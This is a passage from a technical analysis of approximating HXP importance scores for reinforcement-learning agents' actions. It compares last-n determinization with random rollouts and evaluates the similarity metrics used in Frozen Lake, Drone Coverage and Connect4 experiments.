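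The clique construction shows why such an estimate does not get around the theorem. Suppose a graph of 100 vertices contains just one clique of ten, and the agent starts on one of its vertices. The probability of completing the clique is about one in 1.7 trillion. An estimate of 0 would be extremely accurate both for this graph and for one with no such clique. A program would need trillions of random trials to have a good chance of telling the two graphs apart.

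An error of 0.05 is usually acceptable for importance scores, which range from −1 to 1, unless two actions have nearly the same score. It is too large for determining whether an action could ever cause a crash, or whether it raises the probability of a crash from one in a million to one in a thousand. An estimate that was always within a factor of two of the true probability would answer both questions, but in general it is at least as hard to compute as deciding whether the outcome can happen at all, because it must be 0 exactly when the outcome is impossible.

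This kind of relative guarantee is also hard to obtain when searching for the smallest input change that would alter a classifier's output. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys such results. It also proves that, even for simple neural networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within an exponentially large factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

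If an environment's states fit in a table, a program can check whether an outcome is possible without computing any probabilities. It marks the states where the predicate is true, then the states from which the policy could reach a marked state in one step, and continues backwards for as many steps as the horizon allows. Model checkers do something similar. As Kwiatkowska and Parker describe, they identify the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1 before computing any probabilities numerically, which keeps rounding errors out of those answers.

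## Computing scores from fewer scenarios

When an environment has too many states for a table, a program can still score an action by following only some of its scenarios. In the last-n approximation of Saulières and colleagues, the program follows every transition at first, then only the most probable one at each of the last n steps. They also considered following only the most probable transition at every step, which would need the least computation. They rejected this because each action would then lead to a single scenario, with a utility of either 0 or 1, and they found one scenario not informative enough.

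### Every transition first, then only the most probable

On the frozen lake, the most probable transition is always a move in the chosen direction. With a horizon of five and n = 4, the program starts from the three cells the agent might reach with its first move, which have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. From each cell, it follows the policy for four more steps as if the ice were not slippery. The utility is the total probability of the cells whose paths end with the predicate true. With n = 2, the program follows all 27 combinations of moves and slides over the first three steps, then extends each by two steps without slides.

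For the general formula, let All be the operation that moves every state in a list one step forward under the policy and keeps every possible transition. Let Top be the same operation with only the most probable transition, which it treats as certain. Then, for 1 ≤ n < k:

uₙ(s, a) = total probability of the states in Topⁿ(Allᵏ⁻ⁿ(S(s, a))) where the predicate is true

impₙ(s, a) = uₙ(s, a) − average of uₙ(s, a′) over the other available actions a′

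If each step has b possible outcomes, the maximum number of scenarios falls from b^k to b^(k−n). With a horizon of five, these are the maximum numbers for each action:

| Approximation | Frozen Lake | Drone Coverage, wind varying for one drone | Connect4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 243 | 1,024 | 16,807 |
| 1L | 81 | 256 | 2,401 |
| 2L | 27 | 64 | 343 |
| 3L | 9 | 16 | 49 |
| 4L | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The work falls by less than the number of scenarios does, because the program still has to follow each remaining scenario to the horizon. Listing every scenario on the lake takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 transitions, while 4L takes 3 + 3 × 4 = 15, so 4L uses 81 times fewer scenarios but only about 24 times fewer transitions.

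The number of scenarios also still grows exponentially with the horizon unless n grows with it. For a Connect4 history with 12 moves by the agent, n = 4 leaves up to 7⁸ scenarios per action, or almost 5.8 million. Reducing this to 343 requires n = 9. Saulières and colleagues acknowledge in later slides that long histories need many deterministic steps and that this lowers the quality of the scores.

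The published scores don't quite match the published formula. In a five-step history, the formula for 4L has two random transitions, one in S(s, a) and one from All. The 4L scores for the lake history discussed earlier are −0.4, 0.467, −0.467, −0.333 and −0.067, or −6/15, 7/15, −7/15, −5/15 and −1/15. A single random transition produces multiples of 1/15, whereas two would allow any multiple of 1/75. The 4L scores for the two Drone Coverage histories are all multiples of 0.025, which also fits a single random transition. The program probably counted the first transition as one of the k steps, as the table above does.

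Planning software used the same shortcut well before HXP. A planner called FF-Replan can treat the most probable outcome of each action as certain, compute a plan, and replan when something else happens. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) describes this approach as rather crude. The planner it proposes uses fast deterministic planning to estimate the value of states but can still use part of the full probabilistic model, a combination similar to last-n.

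*Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) argues that there is little reason to keep only one outcome of an action, because actions often have two or three outcomes with similar probabilities. In Drone Coverage, for example, the wind pushes right with probability 0.4 and up with probability 0.3. On the more slippery lake, where all three directions are equally likely, last-n would have to pick one arbitrarily. If it always picked the slide to the left, the agent would veer left for the rest of every scenario.

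A planner can recover from a wrong assumption. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. FF-Replan generally sends the robot to the desk first and has it turn back if the cup isn't there, so the robot loses time but still finds the cup. A program computing an importance score can't correct a wrong assumption this way, because it never observes what would have happened after the alternatives.

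Another approximation proposed in the slides keeps the m most probable transitions at every step. With m = 2 and five steps, each action has at most 32 scenarios in any of the three environments. On the lake, these scenarios have a combined probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the utilities would be far too low unless the program rescaled the probabilities. The agent is also equally likely to slip sideways in either direction, so the choice of which slip to keep would be arbitrary and could determine whether the calculation includes a hole beside the agent's path.

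### How large the error can be

Suppose the most probable transition always has a probability of at least q. After the fully branched steps, the last-n approximation gives each state a value of 1 if the most probable path from there ends with the predicate true, and 0 otherwise. The agent would really follow that path with a probability of at least qⁿ. If the value is 1, the true probability is therefore at least qⁿ. If the value is 0, the true probability is at most 1 − qⁿ. The error is at most 1 − qⁿ in both cases, and since the utility is a weighted average over these states, the same limit applies to it:

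|u(s, a) − uₙ(s, a)| ≤ 1 − qⁿ

On the lake, where q = 0.6, the limit is 0.40 for 1L, 0.64 for 2L, 0.78 for 3L and 0.87 for 4L. For the wind, where q = 0.4, the limit for 4L is 0.97. For the Connect4 opponent that followed Player 2's policy but had a 30% chance of playing randomly, q is about 0.74 and the limit for 4L is 0.70.

An importance score is a difference between utilities, so its error could in general be twice as large as the error in a single utility. On the lake, the formula from earlier, (7L − U − D − 5R)/15, gives a tighter limit because the actions share most of their possible next cells. If each of the four probabilities is off by up to 0.87, the score is off by at most 14/15 of that, or 0.81. But every exact score on this lake lies between −0.467 and 0.467, so even the tighter limit rules out very little, and anyone relying on last-n has to measure its errors. In the published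 tests, those errors were much smaller on average.

Errors are likely to be smaller in practice because a competent policy often recovers from a slide, and the predicate then has the same value as on the most probable path. An error that affects all actions equally also cancels out when the program subtracts one utility from another.

The shortcut typically changes the size of a score, as the move toward the hole shows. Its exact score is 0.315, but its 4L score is 0.467, the maximum, which is possible only if L is 1 and the other three probabilities are 0. The calculation treats the other cells as perfectly safe because the agent could fall from them only by sliding later. The verdict is still right, but the score no longer reflects that later risk.

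### A case where the verdict is reversed

A predicate that depends on several late steps can produce the largest error that the bound allows. Suppose an agent must choose between two routes to the goal. Action A takes the agent safely to the start of a strip of ice with holes on both sides, where it must then make three moves without sliding. Each move succeeds with probability 0.6, so the true utility of A is 0.6³ = 0.216. Action B puts the agent on a ferry that reaches the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise never leaves.

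| Approximation | Utility of A | Utility of B | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.216 | 0.5 | −0.284 |
| 1L | 0.36 | 0.5 | −0.14 |
| 2L | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3L | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The exact score shows that choosing A was a mistake. With 2L, A already looks like the better choice, and with 3L it seems certain to succeed. B's score stays exact because its only chance event occurs in the first step, where the program still follows every transition. Last-n therefore favors actions whose risks come late over those whose risks come early, at least when the most probable outcome is the good one.

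On the lake, falls tend to come from slides. The approximation leaves slides out of the last n steps, so it overestimates the chance of late success and underestimates the chance of late failure. If an agent walks beside a hole for the last four steps, with a 0.2 chance of sliding in each time, its probability of falling is 0.59, but 4L computes it as 0. This is a serious weakness for anyone investigating accidents, because accidents often come from the events the method leaves out.

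In Connect4 the error can be in the opposite direction, because the most probable transition is a strong player's reply. If Player 2 would find the single winning reply in the earlier example, last-n treats the loss as certain rather than about 0.74 probable, which makes a late mistake look worse than it was. A reviewer can't correct for the error without knowing which kind of event is most likely in the environment.

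### Estimating scores from random rollouts

A program can instead run the policy in M random scenarios, called rollouts, and estimate the utility as the share in which the predicate holds. Slides, gusts and unexpected replies then occur with their true probabilities, including in the last steps, so the estimate is right on average.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of rollouts needed for an error of at most ε with a confidence of 1 − δ:

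M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For the error of 0.05 and the confidence of 95% used earlier, M is 738. M does not depend on b or k. In the choice between the strip and the ferry, 738 rollouts per action would normally put A between 0.17 and 0.27 and B between 0.45 and 0.55, which is enough to give the right verdict.

On the lake, an exact calculation follows 243 scenarios for each action, fewer than the 738 rollouts that sampling needs, so sampling would waste time. In Connect4, the exact calculation may need 16,807 scenarios. At a horizon of ten, the scenario counts rise to 59,049 for the lake and about 282 million for Connect4, while the number of rollouts stays at 738, although each takes twice as long.

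In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) consider this formula inefficient for estimating probabilities. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes and would reduce the number of rollouts from 738 to about 400. They also warn that many tools use textbook intervals that are wrong more often than their stated error rate. With the simplest of these, a program that observes no crashes in 738 rollouts would report a crash probability of 0 with no uncertainty. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result is 0 to 0.5%.

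A score needs somewhat more rollouts than a utility because it combines several estimates. By the same inequality, scoring an action with m alternatives takes 1 + 1/m times as many rollouts per action, which is 984 on the lake and 861 in Connect4. For all five scores in a history to be within 0.05 simultaneously with 95% confidence, each action needs 1,413 rollouts on the lake and 1,237 in Connect4. The whole history then takes 28,260 rollouts on the lake, compared with 4,860 scenarios for the exact computation. In Connect4 it takes 43,295 rollouts, compared with as many as 588,245 scenarios.

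HXP uses only the average utility of the alternatives, so the program can save rollouts by drawing an alternative at random for each rollout instead of estimating every alternative separately. Then 1,476 rollouts for the chosen action and 1,476 for random alternatives are enough to estimate one score to within 0.05, however many actions there are. In Connect4, this reduces the total from 6,027 rollouts to 2,952. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses an estimate of this form to reward software engineering agents during training. On average, the estimate equals the value of the action taken minus the average value of the sampled alternatives. This difference is HXP's importance score if the alternatives are equally likely and the reward is 1 when the predicate holds.

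Sampling would also have removed the need to fix the wind for three of the drones in Drone Coverage. A rollout only has to draw one gust per drone at each step, so a program could estimate scores for the wind that the drones trained on with no more rollouts than before. The program would need a simulator that it can reset to any state in the history, but it wouldn't need the probabilities.

The disadvantage is that the result changes from one run to the next. In the lost Connect4 game, the two highest exact scores are 0.234 and 0.256. To rank them reliably, the program would need to estimate both to within about 0.011, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes almost 17,800 rollouts per action. Following all 16,807 scenarios would take less computation and give the exact ranking. With only 738 rollouts, two users who ask about the same history might see different moves ranked as the most important.

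The last-n approximation always gives the same answer, but that answer has a systematic error. Repeating the calculation cannot reduce the error, and the result does not show how large it is. The program can reduce n, but each reduction by one multiplies the number of scenarios by b. With rollouts, the error shrinks predictably but slowly as the program draws more of them, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

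### Rare outcomes

If a crash happens once in a thousand scenarios, there is a 48% chance that 738 rollouts will include none. Budde and colleagues note that for rare events a user may want to limit the error relative to the true probability. To estimate a probability of one in a thousand to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, the program would need roughly 384,000 rollouts.

The last-n approximation has an advantage here if the rare event comes early. The program follows every transition in the first k − n steps, so it includes even the least likely gust in those steps, with the correct probability. If the gust comes in the last n steps, the calculation leaves it out.

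Importance sampling is a standard way to study rare outcomes with fewer rollouts. The program makes the relevant events more frequent in the simulation. To compensate, it weights each rollout by its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation. Suppose the agent falls only if it slides to the same side three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. If the program raises the probability of that slide to 0.5, the probability of a fall rises to 0.5³ = 0.125. Each fall then has a weight of (0.2/0.5)³ = 0.064, and 0.125 × 0.064 gives the correct probability of 0.008.

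With 738 rollouts, the altered simulation produces about 92 falls instead of six, and the typical error drops from about 41% of the true value to about 10%. But this method requires knowing the transition probabilities and which events lead to the outcome. If the altered simulation makes an important path less likely, a few rollouts with very large weights can make the estimate less accurate than one from simple sampling.

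### Using the same random numbers for every action

A score depends on differences in utility between actions, and a program can often estimate a difference more precisely than either utility by using the same random numbers for each action. This technique is called common random numbers. On the lake, the program could draw one number between 0 and 1 for each step and use the same sequence in the rollouts for all four actions. A number below 0.2 would mean a slide to the left of the chosen direction, one above 0.8 would mean a slide to the right, and anything else would mean no slide.

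For two outcomes X and Y, the variance of the difference is:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose two actions have utilities of 0.5 and 0.4. With independent draws, the variance of the difference in a single pair of rollouts is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. Now suppose the draws are shared and the better action succeeds whenever the worse one does. The outcomes then differ in only 10% of pairs, so the variance is 0.09 and the program needs less than a fifth as many rollouts for the same precision. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) proves that any part of the outcome that is the same for every action cancels exactly when the draws are shared.

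Sharing draws can also increase the variance, because a gust to the right may help a drone that has just moved left and harm one that has just moved right. If the two actions in the example never succeeded with the same draws, the variance would rise to 0.89.

The program also has to match the draws to the right events. In Drone Coverage, if a drone crashes in one scenario but not in another, a program that takes the next number from a list may give Blue the gust meant for Red. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, avoids this problem in a simulated office, where a language model performs tasks with software tools that sometimes fail. The program attaches each draw to an event, such as the second use of a given tool on a given record. Sakib shows that, for two runs of the same policy, sharing draws removes exactly the part of the variance that comes from differences between the environments'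 draws. If these differences account for three quarters of the variance in reward, a comparison needs only a quarter as many runs.

With shared draws, the program's average still estimates HXP's interventional comparison, because the program samples the draws afresh instead of inferring them from the history.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested the technique in a simulator where eight agents fight a randomly spreading fire. The test compared one step of the fire with and without one agent's suppression. The variance of the measured effect was 934 times larger with independent random draws than with shared ones. With independent draws, the measured effect was also negative in 46.9% of samples, even though suppression can't increase burning in this simulator.

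The benefit was much smaller over longer periods. For single decisions, Moghaddasi also replayed each of the 20 possible actions to the end of the episode with shared draws and compared its result with the average weighted by the agent's policy. With 16 replays per action, the noise was about as large as the measured differences. In one set of tests, even 256 replays per action, or 5,120 per decision, were too few to rank the actions. This is probably because different actions lead to different fires, so the same random number soon stops having the same effect. Many choices also had little influence on the fire, and small differences take many samples to detect.

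The last-n approximation would not help with this fire, because it branches fully for at least one step. If 30 cells could each catch fire independently, that step alone would have more than a billion possible outcomes.

### Rollouts and the last-n approximation at equal cost

In both the longer and shorter HXP papers, Saulières and colleagues compared last-n only with exhaustive scores. They did not test it against random rollouts, and nobody else seems to have done so. The published averages allow a rough comparison. In Connect4, they imply a typical score error of about 0.04 for 2L and 0.16 for 4L. The same numbers of independent rollouts, 343 and seven per action, would have typical errors of at most 0.03 and 0.20. On the lake, 4L has a typical error of about 0.09, while three rollouts per action could be off by as much as 0.33.

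Last-n is therefore probably the better choice when a program can evaluate only a handful of scenarios and the environment has a clear most probable outcome. When the program can evaluate a few hundred, rollouts are at least competitive, and they also provide an error estimate.

A program could also combine the two methods by branching fully for the first k − n steps and then drawing the last n transitions at random. This would follow as many scenarios as last-n and would be right on average. For the strip of ice, a single draw would still give A a utility of 0 or 1, but the average over many draws would approach 0.216, whereas 3L gives 1 every time.

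## How closely approximate scores agree with exact ones

Saulières and colleagues measured last-n's actual errors by computing both exact and approximate scores for thousands of short histories. They compared the scores using a measure they call similarity and counted how often both methods ranked the same action as most important.

### The similarity score

For a history of k actions, each method produces a list of k importance scores. Let dᵢ be the approximate score of action i minus its exact score. The distance between the two lists is:

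L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

Importance scores lie between −1 and 1, so no difference can be larger than 2 and the distance can't be larger than 2√k. Saulières and colleagues divide the distance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

similarity = 1 − L2 / (2√k)

Similarity is 1 when the two lists are identical and 0 only when every action has a score of 1 in one list and −1 in the other.

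In the formula, L2/√k is the root-mean-square error across actions, which measures the typical size of an error and gives large errors extra weight. The similarity is 1 minus half of this error, so a similarity of 0.95 means a typical error of 0.1 per action. Likewise, if the average similarity over many histories is 0.95, their root-mean-square errors average 0.1.

Few environments use the whole scale from −1 to 1, on which an error of 0.1 is small. On the frozen lake, exact and last-n scores always lie between −0.467 and 0.467, so their similarity can't fall below 0.533. A program that gave every action a score of 0 would still have a similarity of at least 0.767 for every history there.

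### Average errors in the three environments

The test used 1,000 five-step histories for each predicate, all ending in a state where the predicate held. Frozen Lake had three predicates, Drone Coverage ten and Connect4 five, so each approximation, from 1L to 4L, was compared with exact scores on 3,000, 10,000 and 5,000 histories respectively. The table gives the average similarities that Saulières and colleagues report, with the typical error per action in parentheses.

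| Environment | 1L | 2L | 3L | 4L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.992 (0.02) | 0.983 (0.03) | 0.971 (0.06) | 0.954 (0.09) |
| Drone Coverage | 0.992 (0.02) | 0.982 (0.04) | 0.976 (0.05) | 0.964 (0.07) |
| Connect4 | 0.995 (0.01) | 0.979 (0.04) | 0.955 (0.09) | 0.918 (0.16) |

Saulières and colleagues conclude that the approximate scores are of good quality because the similarities are close to 1. That seems right for 1L, where an error of 0.01 or 0.02 would rarely change anyone's view of an action. The conclusion is harder to accept for 4L in Connect4. In the one Connect4 game for which the longer HXP paper gives scores, the most important move has an exact score of 0.256, and a typical error of 0.16 is more than half of that.

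For Drone Coverage, the longer paper separates local predicates, which are about one drone, from global ones, which are about all four. With 4L, the similarity is 0.961 for local predicates and 0.967 for global ones. One drone probably has less influence on what happens to all four, which would make both the scores and their errors smaller, but the paper doesn't give the average size of the scores. All Drone Coverage results are for the simplified wind.

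The papers report only the average similarity, not how much it varies between histories. An average of 0.954 on the lake could mean that nearly every history has a typical error of about 0.09, or that nine histories in ten have no error and the tenth has a similarity of 0.54, almost the lowest possible. The actual spread is surely between these extremes, but someone investigating a single accident would want to know how bad the worst histories are.

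### Running times

The same test measured how long each method took to explain a history, in seconds:

| Environment | Exact | 1L | 2L | 3L | 4L | Speed-up with 4L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | about 6 times |
| Drone Coverage | 27.94 | 18.95 | 7.69 | 2.63 | 0.81 | 34 times |
| Connect4 | 21.51 | 20.49 | 6.51 | 1.58 | 0.33 | 65 times |

Approximation was unnecessary in the lake environment because the exact scores took 0.006 seconds. In the other two environments, half a minute is still a tolerable wait for someone who wants a single explanation. The time saved matters more when there are many histories to explain. For 10,000 Drone Coverage histories, the exact scores would take about 78 hours and the 4L scores a little over two hours.

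The speed-ups are much smaller than the reduction in scenarios, partly because 4L still has to follow its few scenarios to the horizon, so the number of transitions falls by less.

The other part is probably the time it takes to run the policy. On the lake the policy is a table, but in Drone Coverage and Connect4 it is a neural network, which usually takes longer to run than moving a drone or dropping a token. The number of policy decisions also falls less than the number of transitions. Scoring one Connect4 move exactly takes up to 2,800 decisions from the agent's network. With 4L, it takes 28 from the agent's network and 28 from the opponent's, so the total falls by a factor of 50.

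| Environment | Reduction in scenarios with 4L | In transitions | In network decisions | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 81 | 24 | none needed | about 6 |
| Drone Coverage | 256 | 68 | 21 | 34 |
| Connect4 | 2,401 | 560 | 50 | 65 |

These estimated reductions assume the maximum number of outcomes at every step and a separate network call for every decision. The measured speed-ups for Drone Coverage and Connect4 fall between the estimated reductions for the last two kinds of work, as expected if both take time. On the lake, steps that take a fixed time, such as setting up the calculation, may account for much of the remaining time, and the times are so short that rounding alone makes the speed-up uncertain.

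The count of network decisions also helps explain why 1L was only about 5% faster than the exact calculation in Connect4, although it follows a seventh as many scenarios. Both methods branch fully until the opponent's last reply, so both need the same 2,800 decisions from the agent's network. At the last reply, the exact calculation generates up to 16,807 final boards, while 1L generates 2,401. But 1L has to run Player 2's network to find the most probable reply for each of those 2,401 boards, which brings its total to 5,201 network decisions. In one game, 1L was slower, taking 7.5 seconds compared with 6.74 for the exact calculation. Saulières and colleagues attribute this to the time spent running Player 2's network.

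2L reduces the number of network decisions to 1,428 and the average time to less than a third of the exact method's, but its typical error is still only 0.04. In Connect4, 1L is of little use, since a user who can wait 20 seconds may as well get the exact scores.

All these speed-ups are relative to a program that lists every scenario. Merging scenarios would speed up the exact calculation, at least on the lake, so approximation would save less time.

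### How often both methods pick the same action

An error in the scores may not matter to the user if the same action still ranks first. According to Saulières and colleagues, the approximate and exact methods picked the same most important action in 86.91% of histories for Frozen Lake, 87.75% for Drone Coverage and 76.19% for Connect4. In Drone Coverage, agreement was slightly higher for global predicates (88.93%) than for local ones (86.57%).

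Picking one of the five actions at random would match the exact method 20% of the time, so the approximation clearly retains most of the information about which action matters. But random choice is a weak baseline, because if the decisive move in a lost Connect4 game is often the last one, always choosing the last move could match the exact method much more than 20% of the time. The papers don't test any simple rule like this.

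The published figures average over all the predicates and all four approximations, which makes them hard to apply, because a user would run only one approximation. If agreement falls as n rises, as similarity does, it is lower for 4L than the published figures. For example, if 1L agreed with the exact method in 95% of the Connect4 histories, the other three approximations would have to average about 70%.

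Top-action agreement also counts trivial and serious disagreements the same way. If two actions have almost the same exact score, it hardly matters which one the user sees, but the explanation is wrong if the program shows an action that made no difference and leaves out the one that caused the failure. The published percentages don't show how many disagreements were of each kind.

### Why Connect4 has the largest errors

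Connect4 has the smallest average error of the three environments with 1L but the largest with 4L. Its error grows about 16-fold from 1L to 4L, compared with about sixfold on the lake. Saulières and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the explanations below are conjectures.

The simplest explanation is that Connect4 has more outcomes to leave out. On the lake, the program keeps a transition with probability 0.6 and drops two slides, while in Connect4 it keeps one of the opponent's replies and drops up to six. A single reply at the end of five rounds may seldom decide whether the predicate holds, which would explain why 1L does so well. Four replies in a row give the opponent much more influence over the game.

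The choice of opponent may matter even more. The papers leave out the reply probabilities, but the published 4L scores for the lost game are consistent with equally likely replies. The first four scores are −0.167, −0.067, 0.1 and 0.5, or −5/30, −2/30, 3/30 and 15/30. On a board with six open columns and six equally likely replies, each utility would be a multiple of 1/6, and averaging over the five alternatives would produce multiples of 1/30. The fifth score, 0.393, also fits if one of the agent's possible moves would fill another column and leave only five replies.

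The exact calculation may therefore treat every reply as equally likely, which would also explain why it doesn't need Player 2's network. If so, last-n in Connect4 replaces an opponent that plays at random with one that plays well, for up to four replies in a row. This differs from leaving out unlikely scenarios, because Player 2's reply would be no more probable than any other.

The scores of the lost game are consistent with this. A strong opponent is more likely to punish a mistake, and 4L gives the last two moves scores of 0.5 and 0.393, compared with 0.234 and 0.256 in the exact calculation. The program's source code is public, so readers can check which probabilities it uses. If it does treat replies as equally likely, part of the error in Connect4 comes from using two different models of the opponent, and using one model throughout might give better results.

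Top-action agreement could be lower in Connect4 simply because the leading actions have similar scores more often than in the other environments. A small error can change the order of actions with similar scores, so agreement would be lower even with the same errors. Results for each predicate would help to separate these explanations, but the papers give only averages for Connect4.

### A lost game of Connect4

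The lost game also shows a weakness in the similarity score. Saulières and colleagues give the scores of all five moves for the predicate "lose" but not the similarities, which can be calculated from their formula. The last two rows of the table are made-up lists for comparison.

| Method | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.053 | −0.082 | −0.046 | 0.234 | 0.256 | 1 |
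| 1L | −0.077 | −0.074 | −0.023 | 0.279 | 0.320 | 0.981 |
| 2L | −0.066 | −0.061 | −0.016 | 0.276 | 0.349 | 0.976 |
| 3L | −0.067 | −0.046 | 0.040 | 0.286 | 0.421 | 0.956 |
| 4L | −0.167 | −0.067 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.393 | 0.921 |
| Every score 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.919 |
| Exact scores doubled | −0.106 | −0.164 | −0.092 | 0.468 | 0.512 | 0.919 |

For 4L, the differences from the exact scores are −0.114, 0.015, 0.146, 0.266 and 0.137. Their squares sum to 0.124. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.158, and subtracting half of that from 1 gives 0.921. This is close to the average of 0.918 for 4L in Connect4, so the game is ordinary by this measure.

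A list of five zeros has a similarity of 0.919, almost the same as 4L, even though the zeros contain no information about the game and the 4L scores correctly identify the last two moves as the ones that did most to lose it. Doubling every exact score keeps all the actions in the right order with the right signs, but it also gives a similarity of 0.919, because each error is then as large as the exact score itself, just as it is for the zeros.

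With 4L, the top action changes from the fifth move to the fourth. This is harmless because the fourth move's exact score is only 0.022 lower. If an approximation had instead swapped the exact scores of the third and fifth moves, the user would see the third move, which made a loss slightly less likely than the average alternative would have. The user would then look at the wrong part of the game, even though the list's similarity would be 0.904, not much lower than the 0.921 for 4L.

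A list of zeros is more similar to the exact scores when those scores are small, and in this game they are fairly small. In a game that the agent won, Saulières and colleagues report exact scores of 0.304, 0.367, 0.092 and 0.08 for the last four moves over a four-step horizon. Four zeros would have a similarity of 0.877 to these scores.

The lost game is thus an unfavorable example for 4L and doesn't show that 4L is generally no better than zeros. But the same comparison would have been easy to make for all 5,000 histories, because the exact scores were already available. Without it, it is unclear how much of the average similarity of 0.918 reflects real agreement and how much comes from scores that are close to 0 anyway.

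### Comparing order, sign and importance lost

Researchers who compare explanations of other machine learning models have also had to choose how to measure agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods that score a model's input features. When asked what counts as disagreement between two explanations, 21 mentioned a difference in the top features, 19 mentioned a difference in signs, and 18 mentioned a difference in the order of the top features. All but one thought the scores were not directly comparable across methods.

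That last objection doesn't apply to HXP. The interviewees' methods produce scores with different meanings, but exact and last-n scores both estimate the same difference in probability, so their values can reasonably be compared. A user who wants to know how much an action mattered also needs the value to be right. But HXP's main output to the user is a choice of action, and for that the order of the scores matters more than their values.

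Krishna and colleagues propose six measures based on the interviews. One is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one also requires each feature to have the same rank. For the two most important moves of the lost game, 4L scores 1 on the first measure, because both methods pick the fourth and fifth moves, and 0 on the second, because they rank them in the opposite order. The first measure better describes what a user would learn from this game.

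Another measure, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also uses, is the share of feature pairs that two explanations rank in the same order. In the lost game, the exact and 4L scores agree on eight of the ten pairs of moves. The exceptions are the first and second moves, which hardly matter, and the fourth and fifth.

The longer HXP paper gives the scores for four histories, and the table below applies several measures to them. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. "Importance lost" is the highest exact score of any action minus the exact score of the action that 4L ranks first.

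| History and predicate | Similarity of 4L | Similarity of zeros | Rank correlation | Matching signs | Importance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, in a hole | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.70 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Drone Coverage, Yellow's maximum reward | 0.976 | 0.865 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Drone Coverage, one drone per region | 0.996 | 0.817 | 0.92 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Connect4, lose | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 0.022 |

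In the first three histories, 4L is clearly better than a list of zeros. Its typical error is 55% smaller on the lake and 83% and 98% smaller in the two Drone Coverage histories, but only 3% smaller in the Connect4 game. Comparing scores with a trivial answer in this way would make average similarities much easier to interpret.

Rank correlation counts a mistake at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, so it is lowest for the lake history even though 4L picks the right action there. Sign agreement gives too much weight to tiny scores. In both Drone Coverage histories, the only mismatch is the last action, whose exact score of 0.002 or 0.005 becomes 0 with 4L. The mismatch in Connect4 is a little more meaningful, since the third move goes from slightly reducing the chance of a loss (−0.046) to raising it (0.1).

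The mistakes at the bottom of the lake's list matter if the user asks about the opposite predicate, "the agent is not in a hole". The exact method then picks the first move, as shown earlier. 4L ranks the third move first with 0.467, although its exact score is only 0.262, and 2L ranks the fourth move first. The similarity is the same for both questions because reversing all the signs leaves the size of every error unchanged, even though the approximation gives the right answer to only one of them.

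Importance lost is probably the most useful of these measures for a method that shows a single action. It ignores changes of order among actions that the user never sees, and it treats a near-tie as a near-tie. Saulières and colleagues don't report it, but the similarity puts an upper limit on it. Suppose the exact method puts action i first and the approximation puts action j first. The approximate score of j must be at least as high as that of i, so the exact score of i can exceed that of j only because of errors in those two scores. This gives:

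importance lost ≤ |dᵢ| + |dⱼ| ≤ √2 × L2 = 2√(2k) × (1 − similarity)

For five-step histories, the limit is about 6.3 times the difference between the similarity and 1, and it also applies to averages. With 1L, the average importance lost is therefore at most about 0.05 on the lake and in Drone Coverage, and 0.03 in Connect4, which supports the conclusion that 1L is accurate. With 4L, the limits are 0.29 on the lake, 0.23 in Drone Coverage and 0.52 in Connect4, which are too loose to be of much use. The actual losses may be far smaller. In the lost game, for example, the limit is 0.50 but the loss is 0.022.

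Squared error is also the usual measure in methods that approximate other kinds of explanation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) score the features of an agent's state instead of its actions. A feature's Shapley value is the average contribution it makes when it becomes known, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. Computing it exactly requires considering every subset of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Their method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to predict the values for all states at once, so many explanations share the same training computation.

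The training minimizes squared errors, and Beechey and Şimşek prove that a sufficiently flexible network would give exact Shapley values if it reached the lowest possible error. Last-n has no comparable guarantee for a fixed n, because its error is systematic. But if the network stops short of the optimum, a small average squared error doesn't ensure that the most important feature ranks first, which is also a weakness of the similarity score.

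### What five-step histories leave open

Saulières and colleagues list the restriction to short histories as one limit of their method. The tests go no further than five steps and n = 4, so it is not known how much accuracy last-n loses on longer histories.

The published Connect4 results give average errors for only four values of n, at a single horizon, which is too little to predict the error for larger n. The errors for n from 1 to 4 are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which happen to grow almost exactly with the square of n. In the earlier example, a history with 12 moves by the agent needed n = 9. If the pattern continued, the error for n = 9 would be about 0.8 and the scores would be worthless. But the error could just as well level off, since a game that is already decided by the fifth round can't change much afterward.

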